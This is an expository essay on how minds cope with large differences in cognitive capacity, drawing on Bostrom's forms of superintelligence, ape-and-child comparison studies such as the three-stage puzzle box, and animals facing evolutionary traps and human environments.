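# How minds cope with cognitive capacity far beyond their own

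## What a capacity gap is and what can follow from it

A capacity gap is a large difference in cognitive capacity, either between two minds or between one mind before and after a change. Cognitive capacity is the amount of information that a mind can hold, pass between its parts and process per unit of time. Such gaps come up in psychology, neuroscience, the study of animals, philosophy and AI research, and the question in each field is much the same: what happens to a mind that has to deal with far more capacity than it is used to? The mind may become disoriented, find a way to cope, or close the gap, and any of these may take from an hour to a lifetime.

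A mind can face a capacity gap in two ways. It may meet another mind with more capacity, as a Go player does when playing a program that works through far more continuations than any person could. Or it may acquire more capacity itself, as an adult blind from birth does when a surgeon repairs her eyes and she suddenly receives far more visual information than before, with no practice in handling it. The Go player can resign or copy the program's moves, and remains the same player. But unless the patient keeps her eyes shut, she has to use her new capacity with habits that formed without it.

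A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. Writers on the subject usually consider people encountering such a mind, but people might also acquire greater-than-human intelligence themselves. Two of the ways that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed in *The coming technological Singularity* would have this result, one through very close links between computers and their users and the other through biological improvement of the human intellect.

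### Capacity, knowledge and skill

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives figures for each part of human capacity. Working memory, the information a mind keeps active while it thinks, holds no more than four or five chunks. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, some seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern microprocessor, so anything a brain does in under a second can involve perhaps a hundred sequential steps. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, so a signal can travel at most 1.2 metres in ten milliseconds, or 60 centimetres each way. A brain whose parts must all be able to exchange signals within that time can therefore be no larger than a sphere 60 centimetres across, about 0.11 cubic metres.

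These quantities are distinct from knowledge and skill. A chunk is whatever memory treats as a single item, so someone who recognises 1789 as the year of the French Revolution can hold its four digits in one place. Learning the date can free as many as three places, but it doesn't increase the total number.

In the opposite case, which matters more here, a mind has capacity that it has not learned to use. An infant's eyes and ears send signals long before the infant can make much sense of them. Bostrom uses this comparison when he considers brain implants, which a brain might gradually learn to interpret in the same way, but he doubts that this would help much. He argues that human thought is limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data, and that delivering raw data faster would not change that rate.

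It is hard to say how much capacity goes unused even in an ordinary adult. Bostrom cites an estimate that the adult brain stores about one billion bits, and he thinks it unclear whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, gives an estimated storage capacity of 1.25 × 10^12 bytes, ten thousand times as much. The two figures may be compatible, since a brain might hold far less than it could. But they are separate estimates, so the ratio between them doesn't measure unused capacity.

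Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. By capacity he means an ability, which includes the know-how. If capacity means only the ability to process information, lack of training is a further obstacle, and probably the main one for a mind that has just gained more capacity. Chalmers also concedes that the line between circumstances that block a capacity and those in which it is absent is blurry. Similarly, an observer who has only a low score can't tell whether the mind lacks the capacity or doesn't yet know how to use it.

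People disagree about how long the training would take for machines. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) pointed out that a copy of an AI, unlike a human child, can begin with everything its predecessors learned. In an online reading group on his 2014 book of the same title, a commenter on the post *Superintelligence 6* objected that an AI with a better hardware design would not be fully capable in an instant. The commenter compared it with people, who by a rough count need sixteen years to develop their full fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and twenty more to gather the knowledge of a chief hardware architect. The disagreement seems to depend on whether old knowledge fits the new mind. A copy of the same design can take on all of that knowledge, but a mind built differently may not be able to. The 2014 book itself grants that direct transfer of memories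 requires standardised formats, which not every pair of machine minds would share.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His example is a computer emulation of a whole human brain. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

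A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet with present-day technology and a million times the Earth's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He says this is the murkiest of his definitions and explains it by comparison. Such a system's intelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

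Speed and number are both differences of degree, but they have different effects. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little faster than one. Large groups can also have trouble using what they produce. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a commenter working from four lists of significant advances reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and attributed the fall to the scientific community's inability to absorb most of what it produces. If that is right, science as a whole has capacity that scientists do not know how to use. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries,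 and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

The claim of a difference in kind concerns quality. In *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), a mailing-list reply to Bostrom, computer scientist Anders Sandberg held that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but doesn't make its solutions any better. He wrote that a dog uploaded to a computer would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) makes the converse point that an AI limited to human speed by its hardware could still be superintelligent in quality.

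Bostrom argues that such differences are real. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, so computing power alone does not explain human abilities. Chimpanzees and dolphins still fall far short of people in many abilities after intensive training by human instructors, so a lack of teaching does not explain the difference either. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Bostrom infers that particular talents depend on particular circuits, and that there may be talents for which no human has the circuit.

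The border between degree and kind is less firm than this reasonable inference suggests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it remembers at least four items. An animal that remembers three cannot see the pattern at all, so one more item of memory, a difference of degree, produces a new ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, explain human uniqueness in general by this kind of growth. The elephant does not decisively refute them, because their theory concerns how much information a mind can process and share among memory, attention and learning, and a large brain might do rather little of that. The opposite extreme is cognitive closure, the idea that a mind's make-up can prevent it from ever forming certain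 concepts.

There is also no agreed unit for the size of a gap. Bostrom measures by the distance from people to apes and elephants. Chalmers reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and he assumes for simplicity that a measure of intelligence exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such scale would be arbitrary. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, so someone has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and equally plausible weights may give the same system very different scores. They conclude that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it. For example, a game of Go can establish that a program is far better than its opponent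 at Go, but not at anything else. It is therefore safer to state a gap task by task, or in a component of capacity that can be counted, such as places in working memory.

### Disorientation, adaptation and catch-up

Disorientation is a drop in a mind's performance or judgement caused by encountering or receiving more capacity than it can use. Adaptation is behaviour that works in the new situation even though the gap, or the lack of understanding, remains. Catch-up occurs when either the gap itself or the difference between the capacity a mind has and the capacity it uses shrinks measurably over time.

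An invented case shows how an observer would tell them apart. A clerk routes parcels by rules that refer to several details of each parcel at once. Overnight her working memory grows from four places to eight. Before the change she scored 60 on a weekly test, about the best anyone manages with four places. People who have had eight places since childhood and have practised the job as long as she has average 100. Her employer needs a score of 65. Each week she also routes a second set of parcels under unfamiliar rules, to test whether she understands the task or only follows a fixed procedure.

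| Time | Score | Points below 100 | Score under unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | (she lacks the capacity) | 58 |
| First day after | 44 | 56 | 40 |
| Week 4 | 68 | 32 | 42 |
| Week 12 | 68 | 32 | 42 |
| Week 20 | 84 | 16 | 66 |
| Week 28 | 92 | 8 | 84 |
| Week 36 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

On the first day she is disoriented by 16 points because her old way of grouping details no longer works and she has no other. By week 4 she has learned to treat her eight places as two lists of four and check one list after the other. This trick satisfies her employer, and nothing changes for two months. She has adapted, but her score falls to 42 under the tester's unfamiliar rules, because the trick works only for the rules she built it for. Catch-up starts after week 12, when she begins to use all eight places together. The distance to 100 then halves every eight weeks, and this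 halving time measures how fast she catches up. At t weeks after the change, the distance is 32 × 2^(−(t − 12)/8).

The curve is tidier than a real one would be. Even here, the first four weeks, when the distance drops from 56 to 32, include some catch-up, and only the flat stretch shows adaptation alone. The conclusion also depends heavily on when the observations are made. Researchers who stopped on the first day would conclude that extra memory does harm, while those who stopped at week 12 would conclude that it brings a modest and permanent benefit.

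When a mind is compared with a stronger one, the same measurements apply, but the stronger mind's score replaces the 100, and that score can change. If a Go player improves by 10 points while the program improves by 30, the gap in scores grows by 20 even though the player has learned something. A player who narrows that gap by studying the program's games has probably made better use of the working memory he always had, so the gap in capacity may not have changed at all.

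### Why the evidence is indirect

The clerk is invented because nobody has observed a mind gain vastly more general intelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that people have no experience of intelligence higher in quality than the top of the present human range, or of human-level minds that run at significantly different speeds. Of his three forms, only the collective one is familiar, from firms, universities and states. Successive AI models often don't provide an example either, because a developer who releases a much stronger model has often trained a new network, which leaves no single mind to test before and after.

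The missing comparison group is an even more awkward problem. The figure of 100 in the clerk's table came from people who had always had eight places, and no such people exist for a capacity that no one has ever had. An observer could still detect a fall below the earlier level and see whether the new behaviour worked, but could not directly measure how much of the new capacity was still idle.

Only partial stand-ins remain, and each is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real case. The gap between a person and a Go program is enormous but confined to one game. Children gain capacity in every area, but they do so over years and gain knowledge along the way, whereas the clerk gained hers overnight, with adult habits already in place. Researchers can set exactly how much text a language model takes into account at one time, and they have no such control over a brain, but it is uncertain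 how closely such a model resembles a person. The patient who gains sight late is in some ways the nearest case, because she is an adult and the change is sudden. But her species has always had eyes, and a capacity that none of her ancestors had might be much harder to learn.

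## Apes and children given the same tasks

Bostrom measures superintelligence by the distance between people and apes. Unlike the other distances he discusses, this one can be tested directly, because both apes and people exist. A psychologist can give the same box to a chimpanzee and a three-year-old child and count what each gets out of it. Researchers mostly agree on the results of such comparisons, but they disagree about whether children do better because they have more general capacity or because they have a particular ability that apes lack.

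### The information-capacity theory

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the difference to general capacity. They argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which hold that one specialised ability, such as grammar or insight into other minds, made people different. These theories name different abilities, so they can't all be right. Cantlon and Piantadosi's measure, information capacity, covers both storage and transmission between parts of the mind. Transmission matters because better tool use would do an animal little good if its memory could not access what it had learned. They propose that evolution raised this capacity across the whole human mind.

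For a biological basis, they point to the number of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The size of the pool of cells that produces neurons, and how long it keeps producing them, determine this number before birth. The period is longer in humans than in other primates. Evolution could probably lengthen it fairly easily, whereas they say nobody has explained how a new mental module would arise in humans alone. The theory also helps explain why crows do about as well as monkeys on many tasks, since their neurons are about as densely packed. But most of this evidence is correlational, and a neuron count doesn't measure how many bits a mind can process.

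The theory makes three predictions. Other species should have some success at every kind of task that supposedly only people can do. They should also do measurably worse than people on simple tests of learning and memory, even when the tests don't involve social skills or language. Finally, small increases in capacity should sometimes produce entirely new abilities.

Simple tests do show large differences between species. In the oddity task, an animal finds food by tipping over whichever of three wooden objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. Evolution is unlikely to have given people a special ability for this task, so the result suggests that they learn faster in general. In a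 test of memory for a sequence of positions, baboons reliably remembered three or four items and people six. Memories also fade about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys.

None of these numbers measures capacity alone. Cantlon and Piantadosi concede that species may differ in motivation and in how much accuracy they give up for speed. People can also put the items into words, which take up less room in memory.

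### The three-stage puzzle box

Cantlon and Piantadosi also use an experiment that its designers explained quite differently. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. An animal that pushed a door sideways got a piece of carrot. If it then pressed a button, the door slid further and it got apple. If it then turned a dial, the door slid further still and it got grapes. Children got stickers that were larger and more attractive at each stage.

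The researchers gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. One chimpanzee out of 33 reached the third stage and four more reached the second. No capuchin got past the second. Fifteen of the 35 children solved the box, although they had it for a far shorter time. In four further groups, the researchers trained one female chimpanzee to perform all three stages in front of the others, but this helped very little.

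The chimpanzees were motivated to get the food. They could smell it through holes in the doors, and in 29 cases they pushed stalks through the holes to fish for it, each time trying to get the best food available.

Dean and colleagues credited the children's success to the way they treated one another. They recorded 23 cases of a child instructing another in words ("push that button there") and 215 of a child giving away a sticker, but saw no teaching or gifts of food among the apes and monkeys. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied others. They doubted that cleverness could explain the pattern, because the child who teaches or gives is not the child who learns.

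This did not show whether a child could solve the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the third stage, seven of them twice.

| Who had the box | Number tested | Time with the box | Reached the third stage |
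|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees in groups | 33 | 30 hours per group | 1 |
| Capuchins in one group | 18 to 22 | 53 hours | 0 |
| Children in groups | 35 | 2.5 hours per group | 15 |
| Children alone | 35 | up to 20 minutes | 9 |

The difference between nine and fifteen is small enough to be chance. Being in a group clearly helped children get started, as 19 of the children working alone never got even the first sticker, compared with 8 of those in groups. So teaching and imitation are useful here, but a child of this age can manage without them.

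This removes part of the social explanation and leaves more room for capacity, but it doesn't establish capacity as the cause. The solitary children had probably used plenty of buttons and dials before, and the experimenter sat with them, told them that the stickers got better and encouraged them to continue. Cantlon and Piantadosi also slightly overstate the social learning of apes and monkeys when they describe them as learning the first two stages from others. Dean and colleagues found social learning among the chimpanzees only at the first stage. One of the researchers says in CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* that the successful chimpanzee's solution didn't seem to spread to the rest of her group.

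### How more memory can produce a new ability

As the pattern ABAB showed, one more item of memory can be enough to produce a new ability. With a harder rule, it also matters what the learner keeps in memory. Suppose a learner has to discover the rule "as many Bs as As" from strings of As followed by Bs, but remembers only which three-letter runs it has seen. From AAABBB it keeps AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB. The string AAAABBB breaks the rule but contains the same four runs, with AAA occurring twice. The learner can't tell the two strings apart, so no number of examples will teach it the rule. A learner that remembers the whole string can pair each A with a B and find that AAAABBB has one A left over.

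A learner with a slightly larger memory of the same sort still fails on longer strings. If it keeps four-letter runs, it can now separate AAAABBB from AAABBB, because only the first contains AAAA. But it can't separate AAAABBBB from AAAAABBBB. In general, a learner that keeps runs of k letters gets the same k + 1 runs from every string of at least k As followed by at least k Bs.

A tally of how often each run occurs would provide enough information to check the rule. In a string of m As followed by n Bs, both at least three, AAA occurs m − 2 times and BBB occurs n − 2 times, so the two tallies match exactly when the rule holds. The tallies take up only a little more memory and make a new ability possible, but the learner must also be able to compare them. Someone who believes that apes lack a special ability could say that this ability is comparing the tallies.

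Cantlon and Piantadosi's best modelling evidence avoids some of this difficulty. Their model searches for a short program that generates a given sequence. For "abbabbabb", the program might repeat "abb" three times. They say a sequence has a pattern when the program is shorter than the sequence. They examined every possible sequence at each length and found that short sequences generally have no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise them. Patterns begin to appear only once the learner can hold more than four or five items in memory.

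Because the learner is ideal, its failure can't be due to stupidity or lack of practice, which makes this a stronger result than any comparison of scores. The exact threshold is less certain because it depends on which operations the model starts with (here repetition, alternation, reversal and several others), and a different set might move it. The model also shows only what a small memory rules out, not whether an ape with a larger memory would actually find the patterns.

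They also cite a theorem from computer science. If the memory a computer may use on an input of length n is less than log(log(n)), it can recognise only the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of memory states could, and "as many Bs as As" is not one of these. But the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while apes and people have finite brains and deal with short inputs, so it is probably best to treat the theorem as an analogy.

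### Cultural intelligence

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people beat apes by a similar margin at everything, as one might expect if people simply had more general capacity. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do.

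On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, and the apes 33 to 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues take this to support the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. These skills appear early, and children use them to learn everything else that people in their society know. On this account, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

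Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that social learning needs more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That is plausible for a long demonstration but less so for gaze following, which doesn't obviously require more memory than tracking a reward while its hiding places change position, a task at which the chimpanzees beat the children. The children's ages are also a problem for this reply. Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat a claim that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three, but these children were younger than that and already far ahead of the apes on the social tasks.

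The test was not entirely fair to the apes, though, because a human experimenter gave all of it. The apes, unlike the children, had to read the gestures of another species. They had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The study is quite strong evidence against a uniform advantage in capacity, but weaker evidence for an inborn social skill.

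### Reasoning about relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) claim that reasoning separates human minds from animal minds. Animals can learn relations that they perceive, such as one object being larger than another. In their view, only people can reason about how one relation resembles another when the things themselves look nothing alike. A preschool child, for example, can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The title refers to Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Cantlon disagrees with the paper in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*. She says "We think Darwin was right" and adds that in this case differences in degree lead to a difference in kind.

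Several species seem to pass tests of this ability. In relational matching, an animal that sees AA should choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF should choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can succeed without any idea of sameness by choosing the picture with about as much variety as the one it was shown.

In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned a matching task with pictures of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the number of icons in the sample from 16 to 2. This hardly affected the people's performance. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance level when they were different.

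Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this odd result. A picture whose icons are all alike has an entropy of 0, and one with n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n bits. Sixteen different icons give 4 bits, but two give only 1 bit, and 1 is much easier to confuse with 0. Two baboons are a small sample, but pigeons and other baboons also find it easier to tell same from different with 16 items than with 2.

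Both sides can explain this result, so the experiment doesn't decide between them. It seems to count against the capacity theory, because fewer icons should be easier to handle. But Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that comparing two relations always involves at least four things, however few icons the picture has. On that reading, the baboons judged variety because they couldn't hold all four in mind, and this method worked poorly when pictures had few icons.

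Povinelli (2004) had earlier proposed a related limit in *Of apes & men*, arguing that chimpanzees form concepts only of things they can observe, not of unobservable things such as forces or beliefs. In one of his experiments, a chimpanzee could beg for food from a person with a blindfold over her eyes or one with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children chose the person who could see them, and the chimpanzees did not. It is hard to attribute this difference to the amount of information, because everything relevant was visible. But Cantlon and Piantadosi would say that connecting a face, a blindfold and what someone can see already takes some capacity.

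### What would decide between the theories

The most useful experiment would change only how much an animal has to hold in mind. A researcher could keep all the items on display, or slow down a demonstration so that the ape can follow it one step at a time. If apes then reasoned about relations, limited capacity would be the better explanation, but if they failed even with nothing to remember, Penn and colleagues would have a strong case.

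When adults have to keep something else in mind while solving an analogy, they match things more by how they look and less by how they are related. So people with less memory to spare behave a bit more like apes. This makes it likely that relational reasoning needs capacity, but it may need something else as well.

The evidence from training with symbols is more ambiguous. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, which is expected if a token represents a relation as a single item and frees some memory. But the result would also fit a possibility raised by Lupyan (2008) in *Taking symbols for granted?*, that external symbol systems are themselves the source of the discontinuity. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested giving animals the early experiences that lead to relational thought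 in children, but noted that nobody yet knows what those experiences are.

To test the cultural hypothesis, researchers would need social and physical tasks that demand the same amount of information. If children still had a much larger lead over apes on the social tasks, general capacity could not fully explain the difference. But researchers would have to measure the demands in advance, which Cantlon and Piantadosi admit is hard. Until that is possible, they can explain almost any failure by saying the task was too demanding, which I think is their theory's main weakness.

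Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed the evidence on memory, tools, problem solving, social understanding and communication and found no single uniquely human trait that explains human performance by itself. They think the human advantage comes from abilities that strengthen one another. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) says that the gap between humans and other animals looks so sharp because all the closely related hominids are extinct. If some had survived, the gap might look like a series of small steps.

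### Kanzi and Ayumu

Apes in these experiments usually have far less relevant experience than children. The best evidence on how much more experience would help comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with a great deal of human language. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a study that compared him with a human child who had similar training. Both learned from infancy to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English.

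With this upbringing, the bonobo could carry out sentences that were new to him, such as "Put the ball on the pine needles", and he used word order to distinguish putting water in the coke from putting coke in the water. He understood sentences longer than any he produced. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

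His understanding failed on requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". The words are no harder than those about the ball, but he has to keep two foods, a person and an action in mind together. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory would predict a limit at roughly this point. A defender of inborn grammar would point out that joining two nouns into one phrase also takes grammar, and one bonobo can't settle which explanation is right. Rearing among people seems to have brought him closer to the limits of his capacity without noticeably raising them.

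The chimpanzee Ayumu looks like a counterexample to the theory. He became famous because he seemed to outdo people at a memory task in which numerals appear very briefly at different places on a touchscreen and the player then has to press those places in numerical order. If an ape remembers these better than people do, people can't have more capacity of every kind than apes.

The usual reply is that only the ape had practised. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees trained on the task for a year, completing about 10,000 trials (50 a session, four sessions a week). On a new test with numerals that flashed up for less than a second, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time with six numerals, compared with 80 per cent for people. With five numerals, the chimpanzees were generally within the human range.

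The reply about practice is a good one, but it also applies to children. A four-year-old comes to a puzzle box after years of playing with things that open, and nobody adjusts the child's score for that practice. The chimpanzees' results also show that testing them without training might have been misleading, since an ape that matches people at five numerals can clearly remember five. Still, the skill seems to be narrow. In the game where players turn over cards to find pairs, chimpanzees have trouble keeping track of even four cards, while people can manage twelve. Ayumu's results are better evidence against the claim that people do better on every task than against the claim that they do better in general.

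### Solving a smaller version of the task

Apes and monkeys often respond to a task that is too hard for them by solving a shorter or shallower one. The baboons responded to variety instead of judging sameness. Some chimpanzees poked at the puzzle box with stalks, which would have got them the grapes without the button or the dial. In another standard test, the experimenter keeps food under one of two objects, then switches it to the other, and repeats the switch many times. Apes learn the general rule that they should change their choice when it stops yielding food. Prosimians, the group of primates that includes lemurs, learn each switch as if it were a new problem, so they get the food eventually but take a long time after each reversal.

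This is adaptation, because the behaviour works while the gap remains, but it can also hide the gap. With 16 icons, the baboons seemed to understand the task. The experimenters had to change the task to find out that they didn't, just as the clerk's tester had to use unfamiliar rules. Chimpanzees that have learned to get food out of a tube without losing it in a trap can do the same with a similar tube, but not with one that looks quite different.

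Leaving out steps is sometimes better than copying them all. In an experiment that Laland and Seed describe, a demonstrator taps on a box before raking out a reward. People copy the tapping even though it does nothing, but chimpanzees leave it out.

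## Animals living in a world made by humans

Many animals now live among human buildings, lamps, crops and rubbish. They have more at stake than a laboratory ape, which loses a few grapes when it fails at a puzzle box. Mostly they face things that people made, usually without thinking about animals, and few of them face human intelligence directly. Some species do very badly in these surroundings, others cope, and a few have learned to exploit them.

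### Evolutionary traps

Animals can rarely check in advance whether a nest site or a mate is good, so they rely on cues that accompanied good ones in the past. When people suddenly change the environment, a cue may remain but no longer lead to a good outcome. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an evolutionary trap. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards light, which once led them to the sea. Street lamps now lead many inland, where they die of exhaustion or thirst. Some insects recognise water by the way it polarises light, and lay their eggs on solar panels because these polarise light in a similar way.

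Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, distinguish two kinds of evolutionary trap. In a severe trap, animals prefer the option that is worse for them. In an equal-preference trap, they choose it as often as the better one. The kind of trap can determine whether a population survives. Suppose a population stays steady when each adult leaves one surviving offspring, and adults leave an average of 2 in the old habitat and 0.5 in a new one. If half of them settle in each, the overall average is 1.25 and the population grows. If 80 per cent settle in the new habitat, the average is 0.8 and the population shrinks, even though good habitat is still available.

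Robertson and Blumstein found clear evidence of traps in 100 species. About half of these are threatened with extinction, a larger share than among birds, mammals or amphibians in general. That doesn't show that traps caused these species' decline. Robertson and Blumstein point out that scientists may pay more attention to rare species.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Two biologists working on something else in Western Australia discovered the best-known trap when they noticed large male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles by the roadside. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottles attracted the males because the glass was brown and had small bumps that reflected light much as the tiny pits in a female's shiny brown wing covers do. Gwynne explained in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that males evolved to prefer the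 largest brown female they could find, because larger females carry more eggs. Presumably nothing in the bush had ever been brown, dimpled and far too big to be a female, so the males did not need an upper limit on size.

The two biologists then put out four bottles. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted a total of six male beetles. According to the account quoted in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), none of the beetles left until the researchers removed them. One male stayed while ants bit his genitals. Rentz recalled that pieces of many dead beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

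The brewery removed the bumps from its bottles, which ended the trap, according to Robertson and Blumstein. Gwynne had written to the company about the problem but never got an answer, and he could not verify a television programme's claim that his research led to the change. The males seem to have kept their preference. In 2015, rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of them trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

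The beetle is disoriented in a somewhat loose sense, because it deals with something a human mind produced and never with the mind itself. A natural change could also mislead it. Human capacity matters here mainly because it lets people change things quickly. They can scatter a new object along thousands of miles of road within a few decades, while the beetle's preference took millions of years to form.

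### Why learning often fails to help

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) argues that even animals that are good at learning often fail to escape evolutionary traps. To escape by learning, an animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then change its behaviour, and it can fail at any step. Minnows in water that people have made cloudy can't see a new predator well enough to learn about it. A frog lays her eggs in a pond and leaves, so she never finds out if her tadpoles died because the pond now dries out too early. Other animals can't learn from their first mistake because it kills them.

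Seabirds that follow fishing boats eat the fish that crews throw overboard. This saves them effort, but the fish are unsuitable for their chicks. Learning led the birds into this trap, and to escape it they would have to learn to avoid food that rewards them every time. The review concludes that learning ability alone can be a poor predictor of which animals adjust, and gives the human appetite for sugar and fat as an example of a trap that even very good learners fall into.

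### Brain size and new environments

Across many species, though, larger brains do seem to help. The best evidence comes from animals that people introduced to regions where the species had never lived, since some of these populations lasted and others died out. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Daniel Sol and colleagues (2005) compared more than 600 bird introductions around the world and found that species with larger brains for their body size established themselves more often. They also found evidence that larger brains helped by making birds more inclined to try new behaviour. Sol and others later found the same relation with brain size in more than 400 mammal introductions, even after accounting for how many animals people had released and how varied a habitat the species could use.

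Cantlon and Piantadosi cite this pattern in support of their information-capacity theory. The pattern fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, like their evidence from neuron counts. People also chose which species to move and where, so the introductions were not experiments.

The result is also compatible with the trouble that clever animals have with traps. A flexible bird in a new country can try one food after another and keep eating whatever works. But trial and error doesn't help with a danger the bird can't perceive or a harmful food that tastes good. So a larger brain may improve an animal's chances across many new problems without helping much with a particular one.

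When these introductions succeed, the animals have adapted. They find food and breed, but they understand the people who shipped them across an ocean no better than before.

### Running from human voices

Some animals cope with people by avoiding them. In *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, Liana Zanette and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly animals in and around Kruger National Park do this. They placed cameras with loudspeakers at waterholes. When an animal came near, the device played a short recording and filmed the response. The recordings were of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots and, as a harmless comparison, birds.

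In more than 4,000 trials with 19 species of mammal, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sounds of lions or hunting, and they left the waterhole 40 per cent sooner. This was true of nearly every species, including leopards, giraffes and elephants. The voices scared them more than the dogs and gunshots heard in an actual hunt, so the animals seem to treat people themselves as the danger.

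Running from every human voice can be the best rule for an animal that can't tell visitors apart, even though the rule is crude and most visitors to a national park only want to take photographs. If a voice belongs to a hunter with probability p, staying near a hunter does the animal an average harm of L, and running away does it a harm of C through lost drinking time, then running is better whenever p is greater than C/L. If L is a thousand times C, the animal should run even if only one voice in 500 is dangerous. It can follow the rule without understanding what people want or how a gun works. But an animal that runs from every tourist drinks less, and it can't use the rule to tell when the danger has passed.

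Elephants can use human voices to tell which people are more likely to be dangerous. In *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues in human voices* (2014), Karen McComb and colleagues played recordings to elephant families in Amboseli National Park in Kenya. The recordings were of Maasai and Kamba men saying the same sentence in their own languages. Maasai men sometimes spear elephants, while Kamba men rarely threaten them there. The elephants bunched together and retreated more often when they heard Maasai men, and reacted less to Maasai women and boys. They can't have understood the sentence, but they could tell who was speaking, which mattered most to them.

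### Cockatoos and household bins

Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney take food that people are trying to keep from them. A bird lifts the lid of a bin with its beak and holds it while shuffling along the rim towards the hinge, until the lid falls open. For *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture in an urban parrot*, Klump, Martin and colleagues (2021) asked residents of Sydney and nearby Wollongong whether and when they had seen this. Residents had seen it in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by late 2019.

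If cockatoos learn the technique from one another, it should appear next in suburbs within flying distance of those that already have it, whereas it could appear anywhere if each bird works it out alone. The researchers used this difference in a statistical model that corrected for the number of people reporting from each suburb. They estimated that social learning had brought the technique to about 94 per cent of the suburbs where it occurred. They also identified a second, separate invention in the north of Sydney. The birds' movements differed slightly from place to place, and differed more the further apart the places were.

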